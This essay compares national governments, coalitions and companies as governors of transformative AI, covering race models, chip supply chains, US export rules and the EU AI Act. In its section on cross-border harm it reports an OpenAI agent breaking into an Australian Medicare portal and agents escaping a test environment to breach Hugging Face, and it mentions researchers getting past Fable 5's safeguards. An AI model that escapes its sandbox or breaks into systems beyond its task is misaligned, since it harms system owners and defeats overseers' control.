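# Can international coalitions govern transformative AI better than nation states?

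## What is being compared, and by what standard

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy, security and politics would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed, was using the term in roughly this sense by 2016. Muehlhauser says in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition imagine something far too small. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did during the Black Death or either world war. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) defines the term more loosely, as AI with the potential for profound effects across the economy, the labour market and national security.

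Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than by its abilities, so either could in principle arrive without the other. Most proposals for governing either one assume that both will arrive at about the same time.

Several companies are trying to build transformative AI, and people disagree about whether the final say over it should belong to each national government within its own borders, a group of governments acting together, or the companies' owners.

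### Who builds frontier AI, and under whose law

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains the most capable models of its time. At the end of 2026 the leading ones are American. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The nearest foreign rivals are Chinese, and the size of the gap depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found by mid-2026 that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.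 On a site where people vote between two models' answers, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 in March 2026 and Alibaba's 1,449 (Stanford HAI, 2026), a gap at which the leader would win only about 58% of direct contests. The Epoch figure is probably the better guide to dangerous capabilities, since casual voters seldom test a model on the hardest tasks.

The host state is the country whose law and police reach a developer's headquarters, staff or data centres. For the leading companies, that is the United States. Bostrom lists the tools that the US government already uses on defence contractors. The Defense Production Act lets it make a firm disclose its capabilities and put government orders first, a federal committee can block foreign stakes, and arms-traffic rules limit what a firm may share with foreign nationals. Individual American states are adding their own laws. New York's attorney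 general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, from January 2027, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

China has equivalent power over Alibaba and its other developers. Other governments have less. The European Union can set conditions for selling a model in its own market, and does so through its AI Act. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry, which gives them leverage over the hardware, but their police have no authority over a developer in San Francisco. These countries are middle powers, meaning states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own.

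### Who decides, and what is decided

Proposals for governing AI often treat two separate questions as one: who decides, and what they decide. The decision-maker could be a single state, two states, a limited group, all states, or shareholders. The decisions cover at least four different jobs, which are writing safety rules, verifying compliance (checking by inspection or technical means that a party does what it promised), developing the models, and sharing the proceeds.

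Belfield (2025) assigns these jobs to different institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National governments would regulate training runs above a certain amount of computing power. An international agency would harmonise those rules and check compliance, a chip agreement would deny advanced chips to states without a certified regime, and the United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project. Someone could easily support the inspections but reject the joint project. Bostrom similarly says that the ownership of an AI company is only half of the picture, and that the rules governments impose on it are the other half.

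The grid below places the main options by who decides and by what they decide.

| Option, and who decides | Safety rules | Verification | Development | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National control: each state for its own territory | National law | National inspectors | Private companies or a national project | Taxes, aid and exports, as each state chooses |
| Two-state deal: the United States and China | Limits that both accept, national law for the rest | Mutual checks, if the two agree on them | Separate on each side | Outside the deal unless the two add them |
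| Common-rules coalition: a limited group of states | Shared minimum, applied by national regulators | Joint agency | Private companies | Access to chips and technology for members |
| Jointly owned project: member governments, with votes tied to investment | Members' rules for the project, and a ban on frontier training outside it | Needed to police that ban | The project, through companies under contract | Returns on investment, with a share for some non-members |
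| Companies with worldwide shareholders: boards and investors | Host state's law, and each other state's law in its own market | Host state, plus any treaty | The companies | Dividends, share gains and taxes |
| Global body: all states | One set of rules for everyone | Global agency | Possibly a UN-led project | Terms set by treaty |

Several rows can apply at once. For example, a company with shareholders on every continent could work under a coalition's rules. The rows can also apply in sequence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should focus on domestic governance first, because a country with working practices of its own is better placed to use a later opportunity for cooperation.

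A coalition here means three or more governments that bind themselves to common rules, checks or projects without needing every state to join. Because coalitions consist of nation states, "nations or coalitions" is a slightly misleading way to put the choice. The dispute is over where governments make binding decisions and whether one government can reverse a decision alone. Under a nation-state-based arrangement, each government decides for its own territory, either by itself or through bilateral deals that it can leave at will. If the United States capped the size of training runs by statute, Congress could lift the cap the next year without any other government's consent. If the country had accepted the same cap as a coalition member, it would have to win a vote among the members to lift it, or leave the coalition and accept the consequences.

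By that test, most existing AI diplomacy does not count as a coalition. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) uses the classic definition of multilateralism, coordination among three or more states under general principles, and finds plenty of it in UN resolutions, summits and OECD recommendations. But the commitments he examines are mostly soft law, which no court enforces, and states keep the decisive role from setting the agenda to carrying out agreements.

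By this test, a single institution can also be a coalition for some decisions and under national control for others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a jointly owned project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Forethought wants the United States to run the project day to day and the other members to have real influence over only a small number of decisions. The project would therefore be under national control, with foreign investors, for routine business, and would be a coalition only for decisions such as whether to release a model. A treaty does not settle who is in control either, because the host state could break it and seize the machines. Forethought anticipates this risk. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for them.

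### Votes, contracts and free riders

Under weighted voting, some members' votes count for more than others', usually depending on how much they invested or how much they use the system. If country A puts in 60% of the capital, B 25% and C 15%, and decisions are made by majority, B and C can outvote A when each country has one vote. When votes are weighted by capital, A wins every time, even if B and C both oppose it.

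A supermajority rule softens that by requiring more than half. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, A must win over B or C to pass it, but can still block anything B and C (40% together) propose. Forethought proposes a mixture of majority and supermajority rules. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could pass any ordinary decision alone and could never be outvoted. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders that means six, so any four could stop the United States from changing the values that developers train into the model.

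Governments that pay into a project want work for their own firms, which can raise the project's costs. A "fair return" rule gives each member contracts in proportion to what it paid in. A country that covers a fifth of a $10 billion budget would get contracts worth $2 billion. If a firm elsewhere would have done the same work for $1.5 billion, the project has paid an extra $500 million to keep that member content. Belfield describes a looser version in the F-35 fighter programme, where partners' tiers depend on how much they pay. The tier affects how much technology they receive, their ability to bid for subcontracts, and their place in the queue for aircraft.

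A free rider benefits from others' restraint or spending without contributing. For example, ten states might each be able to slow down risky AI development. A state that slows down loses 4 units and gives each of the ten, itself included, 1 unit of safety. If all ten slow down, each ends up with 6 units (10 gained minus 4 lost). But a state that carries on while the other nine slow down gets 9. Every government can work this out, and if they all carry on for that reason, each ends up with 0.

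One remedy is a club, a coalition that reserves benefits for members or imposes costs on outsiders to make joining worthwhile. In the example, any penalty above 3 units makes joining the better choice. The chip agreement that Belfield proposes would do this by withholding advanced chips from outsiders. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports the criticism that clubs of advanced states create a hierarchy among countries, as many say the nuclear regime did.

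### Six standards for "better"

The first standard is coverage, meaning how much of the dangerous activity an arrangement reaches. American law alone reaches nearly all of today's frontier, which is a strong point for national control, but it doesn't reach China. If the seven-month lag holds, Chinese developers would match the best American models about seven months into an American pause, or perhaps somewhat later if their progress depends partly on American work.

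Another standard is speed, both in setting up an arrangement and in making decisions once it exists. Belfield thinks his institutions may take years or decades to build. Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect AI to be training its own more powerful successors by the summer of 2027. National governments can also be too slow. Bostrom points out that drafting and vetting a regulation takes time under any system, so in a fast transition much would depend on the judgement of whoever held the key posts.

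Enforcement is what happens to a party that breaks the rules. A state can use its own courts and police, while a coalition has to rely on its members' or withhold something the offender needs. Chips are the obvious thing to withhold, since many steps in making them depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list. Catching the offender is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on tools, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance. Until they do, the verification column of the grid is partly aspirational.

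Technical competence means understanding AI models well enough to judge or build them. In mid-2025 Bostrom knew of no frontier AI project run by a national government or an international organisation. Either would have to hire or contract the people who now work for AI companies, so this standard does not obviously favour one over the other.

Security against theft mainly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, the level at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal staff. A hostile state is harder to stop than either of these.

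The last standard is restraint and representation in the use of power. Restraint means that nobody can turn AI against rivals or citizens unchecked, and representation means that the people affected have a say. An arrangement can do well on one and badly on the other. Forethought admits that the founding group it proposes might restrain the United States but leaves out most of humanity.

Feasibility is not one of the six because it concerns whether an arrangement ever starts, and even the best design achieves nothing if no government signs it. Merit and feasibility can differ widely. Belfield ranks a private, a national and a US-led allied project on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five (legitimacy, safety, lack of rivalry, peacefulness and resistance to misuse), second on security and last on feasibility. The ranks are one author's judgement, as he more or less says,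 and they cannot be added up because they do not show how much better first is than second.

The standards also conflict. Sharing control of a model among more governments improves representation, but it also means more people can leak the model. If each government with access had a 2% chance per year of losing the weights to a spy (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of ten governments would lose them is about 18% per year, assuming their failures are independent. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights, if the technology allows it, giving each founding member a piece, and requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone can unlock them. A thief who stole one member's piece could not use it alone. But a thief might still reach the model wherever it runs, and decisions that one government could have made quickly would have to wait for two-thirds of the founders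 to agree.

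## Why national borders may be the wrong unit for governing AI

Governments make law for territories, but a frontier developer can train a model in one country and have suppliers, users and victims in many others. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, used this mismatch to make an early case against purely national control. They argued that rules in some countries do little good if others have none, since a released model can end up anywhere.

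The mismatch argument consists of four claims: harm from AI crosses borders, the inputs to AI cross borders, states that race each other take less care over safety, and one government's decisions bind people abroad who have no say in them. These claims need separate tests because they point to different remedies. Together they make a good case that separate national rules leave gaps, but showing that a coalition would fill those gaps requires a further argument. A coalition without the United States would have changed little in most of the cases below.

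### Harm that starts abroad

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending for OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI's own review found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent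 hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, and nobody notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for reporting security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, sees the email |
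| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator find out |
| 24 September | The public finds out |

The breach therefore went unnoticed for up to 54 days, OpenAI took at least another 29 to report it, and the warning took nine more to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received any formal notice. A strict duty to notify would have removed most of the 29 days and perhaps some of the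 nine, but it could not have shortened the period of up to 54 days when neither OpenAI nor the government knew about the breach.

Other incidents that year are weaker evidence about borders. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but Hugging Face has its head office in New York. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, but does not name the companies' countries. The main evidence is the Australian case, and Australia's Prime Minister described that hack as minor.

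Australia's response so far is national. In November the government proposed an AI safety regulator, with independent evaluation of models, rapid disclosure of incidents and large penalties. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the duties would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such behaviour, because the agent broke no existing law, according to HeadTopics. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a reporting rule.

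For accidents of this size, a reporting rule and someone to sue may be enough. States chose a similarly limited remedy after the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986. Five months later, they adopted a convention that obliges them to warn each other of nuclear accidents but gives no state control over a neighbour's reactors.

The national remedy has limits. Australia can threaten OpenAI because OpenAI sells there, but it can't do the same to a developer with no Australian business. Testing the public version of a model could also miss the risk of an incident like June's, because the agent that got in was an internal one with fewer safeguards. Penalties come after the damage, and if an agent helped someone release a pathogen, the loss could exceed anything its developer could pay. Someone would have to prevent that where the developer trains and runs its models, and a foreign government has no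 inspectors there unless the host state lets them in.

### The route of one chip

Developers train and run frontier models on processors such as Nvidia's B200. Nvidia designs the B200 mainly in the United States, using software from two other Californian companies, Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan.

TSMC prints the finest layers of the circuit with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. Inside the machine, a laser from the German firm Trumpf hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and each droplet gives off a flash of 13.5-nanometre light. Mirrors from Zeiss, also in Germany, focus the light onto a silicon wafer. The light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and most of the light-sensitive coating on the wafer comes from Japan.

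The processor also needs very fast memory. SK Hynix in South Korea is the leading supplier, and TSMC mounts eight stacks of memory beside the processor in a single package. Another company, often in Taiwan or Mexico, builds the packages into servers, which might go to a data centre in Texas. By then the chip has depended on firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and possibly Mexico.

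No country can currently make an advanced chip alone, but that does not show that countries must govern chips together. Airliners and phones have similar supply chains, and firms manage them with contracts under separate national laws. Advanced chips are unusual because some steps have very few suppliers, and nobody could replace the Dutch lithography machines. South Korea is in a weaker position than the Netherlands because Micron, an American company, makes the same kind of memory as South Korean firms.

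A shared supply chain can also give one state leverage over the rest. American export rules cover some goods that foreign firms make with American parts or technology, and after American lobbying the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China lapse in 2019. So the chain partly extends American authority abroad rather than sharing it among the suppliers. The other suppliers' leverage also works slowly, because a Dutch export ban would affect data centres built in later years but not the chips already running in Texas.

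### Racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race to build AI can lower safety. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

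Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and each team can choose only full precautions (1.0) or slightly weaker ones (0.8). The model's assumptions then give these payoffs, with A's first:

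| | B takes full precautions | B cuts to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A takes full precautions | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.54 |
| A cuts to 0.8 | 0.54, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.40 |

If both teams are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI always works. If only A cuts corners, B must beat A's capability by more than 0.2 to win, which happens 32% of the time (0.8 squared, divided by 2). A wins the other 68%, and its AI works in 80% of those cases, so A has a 54% chance of winning with an AI that works. If both cut corners, they are evenly matched again, but a fifth of wins end in disaster, so each team's chance falls to 40%. That is still better than the 32% a team gets by being careful when its rival isn't. Each team therefore does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, but when both do so, both are worse off than if neither had.

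The outcome is worse when teams can choose any level of safety. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it also increases the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), as long as that is below 1. With two teams and the numbers above, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Having five teams would raise the risk to 80%, while halving the enmity between two teams would eliminate it.

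These percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more useful, but even that does not clearly favour coalitions. The model describes competing teams, which may share a government. Several leading developers compete under American law, and Congress could impose the same precautions on all of them without another country's agreement. Borders become a problem when a rival is based in another country, which in practice means China, and a deal between Washington and Beijing might then be enough. A coalition that built its own frontier model would add a competitor, and going from two teams to three raises the risk in this example from 50% to 67%.

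The model is also more favourable to national regulation than its reputation suggests. Suppose one government fixes its developer's safety at 1 by law, and the rival can see that the law will hold. The rival's best reply is then a safety level of about 0.82, because it no longer needs to cut safety so deeply to get ahead. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, and even the country that passed the law gets 0.33, against 0.25 in the unrestrained race. But the rival has to believe the law will last, which favours a coalition if leaving one is harder than repealing a statute.

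Later work questions whether racing is inevitable. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can't respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment, and both lose all future profits if a disaster occurs. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium. Two firms that start level on safety also cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown if each responds only to the current state of the race. This holds even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a two-firm model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Governments that believed the danger was large might therefore slow down with less outside pressure than the 2013 model implies.

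The models also give different results on whether it helps for competitors to know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that this knowledge is harmful. In the two-team example, it raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Both could be right, because inspectors who reveal who is ahead may help if there is an agreement to enforce but make matters worse if there isn't.

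All of this depends on the disaster being shared. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated game in which a company that develops unsafely earns 2.4 per round while a careful rival earns 0.6. If both are unsafe, each earns 2.0, and if both are careful, each earns only 1.0. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the company that has made more progress by the end wins a prize of 100. These payoffs encourage companies to cut corners, but the risk builds up only for the company that takes it. If AI accidents were like that, governments would have much less reason to worry about careless developers abroad.

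### The order to suspend Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

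Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of the safeguards and made Fable 5 identify software flaws. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, though it has an interest in saying so. It trained a new filter against the technique. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

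*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in the settlement to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious use, and that the Commerce Department said it could still reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

Users abroad had no vote, no warning and no way to appeal. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described the episode as a wake-up call and urged more European digital autonomy. According to The Decoder, a European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

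Their complaint is reasonable, but being affected by a decision doesn't by itself entitle people to a share in making it. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowers in Brazil may pay more, but few people think Brazil should have a seat on its board. People have a stronger claim to a say when they depend on something and have no alternative. In June they mostly had one, since Anthropic's older models stayed available. If hospitals and tax offices abroad had relied on a single American model, a suspension of almost three weeks would have been much more serious.

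Part of the problem had nothing to do with borders. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but objected that this order followed no transparent statutory process and gave no specific reasons. Congress could fix that for Americans and foreigners alike, for example by requiring the government to publish its reasons and submit the order to a quick review. If the danger had been real, a state's ability to close access within hours would have been a great advantage, and a body that had to consult twenty governments first might have been too slow.

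### Companies as geopolitical actors

Bremmer and Suleyman think the companies that create AI are themselves geopolitical actors, with a kind of sovereignty over what their models can do and who may use them. They expected a handful of businesses to determine AI's course for the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. They think governments don't understand or control the technology well enough, so they want developers to attend international summits and sign the agreements, with states keeping a final veto.

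The June order is strong evidence against the part of that prediction about Washington, because one letter made a leading developer withdraw its best model the same day. The prediction has held up better for governments that host no frontier developer. OpenAI chose when and how Australia would learn of the breach. Five days after the order against Anthropic, French President Emmanuel Macron was in talks with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit in Evian about supplying advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could negotiate with France much as a government would, but it could not have promised continued access, because the US government could overrule it. For the same reason, it could not have guaranteed any commitment it made in an international agreement.

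Bremmer and Suleyman also argue that AI governance "can have no gaps". Cuts in carbon emissions add up, so a country that makes none withholds only its own share. With AI, they say, a single escaped system could do enormous damage, so everyone is only as safe as the worst-governed country or company. If this is literally true, it counts against coalitions as well as nation states, because a coalition can leave states out.

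Rules that miss some developers can probably still reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe substantially. If three developers each have an independent 5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. Rules that cut the risk to 1% for two of them and miss the third would lower the total to about 7%, roughly half. How much a gap matters depends on which developers are in it, and a coalition without the United States would miss the most capable ones.

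## The case for leaving control with national governments

People who favour national control argue that states already have the powers needed to govern AI, and that an international agreement would probably come too late. If a coalition agreed on safety rules for American developers, American inspectors, courts and customs officers would still have to do most of the enforcing. Supporters of national control doubt that giving other governments a vote over that work would improve it.

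### What only a state can do

A state can send inspectors into a data centre against the owner's wishes, jail an executive who lies to them, and stop a shipment at the port. International bodies have to rely on their members for these powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs countries to let it into their nuclear sites, and when North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009, the agency had no way to send them back.

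A government can also act without waiting for partners. The US Commerce Department released a worldwide rule on AI chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

States also have long practice in keeping secrets. A company can vet its staff, but a state can also tap a foreign agent's phone or imprison him. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes a June order that asks developers to give the government early access to their newest models and puts the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, at the centre of the process. Giving more governments that access would increase the risk of a leak.

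Finally, voters can remove a government that handles AI badly, while nobody can vote out the board of an international agency.

The power to compel people is the best of the four arguments, and the last two are weaker than they look. The National Security Agency lost a huge number of documents to one contractor, Edward Snowden, in 2013. Voters can replace the American government but not the Chinese one, and even in the United States their control is indirect. Congress did not vote on the November chip rule, and the department is taking public comments until 19 January, two months after the rule came into force.

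### Voluntary promises at home

The US government has used that power sparingly on AI safety. In 2023 seven companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, according to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The Trump administration dropped Biden's approach in 2025 and revived part of it with the June order, which is also voluntary. The signed order gives the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in a May draft. PPC Land (2026) cites a consultant who says Trump delayed signing after industry pushback. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, Newsday reports, while Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled".

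On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. A signatory that skipped its audit would break no law. It might face a case for misleading customers or investors if it told them the audit had taken place, but that case would punish only the false claim.

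The accord could still affect what companies do, because they know the government can take a model off the market with one letter, as it did with Fable 5, and so have a reason to stay on good terms with it. But that reason lasts only as long as the people in office care about what companies promised. The accord probably binds its signatories about as much as the current president wants it to, and does nothing about developers that never signed.

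Congress could turn the same promises into law whenever it chose, which is an advantage of national control over a treaty. The record since 2023 also shows how easily one government can drop its own safety policy and then bring it back.

### Selling in Europe on Europe's terms

National governments can regulate foreign companies by setting conditions for access to their markets. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose models, the kind used to build chatbots and agents.

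The Act applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there. The developer must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

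These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model directly, require changes, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose a developer sells €50 billion of services a year, including €10 billion in Europe, where it makes €2 billion of profit. The largest fine would be €1.5 billion. The developer would be better off accepting rules that cost €200 million a year to follow than leaving. If the rules cost more than €2 billion a year, it would do better to leave, and the EU would lose its leverage. Market access therefore gives a government leverage only up to roughly the value of its market to the developer, which is much greater for the EU than for Uruguay.

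The Act also does little about models that never go on sale, such as the one behind the Medicare breach, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

The EU's AI Act shows that territorial law can reach abroad, but it is an awkward example for supporters of national control because the EU is itself a coalition of 27 governments. A Belgian AI Act would have used the same legal mechanism with a much smaller market behind it, which is why small states might want to pool their markets.

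### Following a chip after it leaves the country

Export control works from the other end of the supply chain, by attaching conditions to something that foreigners need. American controls on advanced chips date from October 2022, but they mainly covered shipments, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best processors could rent them in a foreign data centre. The rule of 16 November is meant to stop this. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), issued the rule but says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

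If a German data centre wants to buy 2,000 Nvidia H100 processors, the sale itself may need no licence because Germany is an ally. But the supplier has to find out who will use the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a licence is necessary if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a restricted company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

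A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China. If the German operator rented 400 chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, and another 400 at a linked site in France, the combined 800 would exceed the limit. Renting to a Singaporean start-up that trains models for a Chinese company could also trigger the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

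The conditions still apply after the chips are delivered, even if they are built into a German server. If the operator accepted a large Chinese customer two years after delivery, it would need American permission, even though the chips had never left Germany. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule is stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters need a licence to send covered chips there, whoever the customer is, unless an American company owns the recipient, in which case the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

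No coalition has ever reached so far into the AI industry, or done so in three days, but the loophole had already been open for four years. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If that is right, even perfect enforcement would at first remove only about a quarter of Chinese capacity. It would not affect chips that Chinese companies make themselves or have already smuggled in.

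The United States has also had trouble enforcing its controls. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so. The US government also has reasons to want Nvidia to do well. According to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026), Trump confirmed that he and his officials worked behind the scenes to return Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive after he resigned in November.

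The government's policy has also been unsteady. The Biden administration published a global licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allies at the time. The November rule repealed the scheme. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so investors in Brazil or Malaysia have to guess what the next American rule will be.

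### Two governments that reject outside control

The Trump administration objects to international rules on principle as well as for convenience. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" and to anything that would control or stifle super intelligence. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching. On this view, Americans built the technology and their elected government can watch it, while foreign regulators would mostly slow down the leading country. That fear is reasonable to the extent that other countries want to catch up. It is less persuasive about rules that both leading countries would have to follow, since neither would necessarily lose its position.

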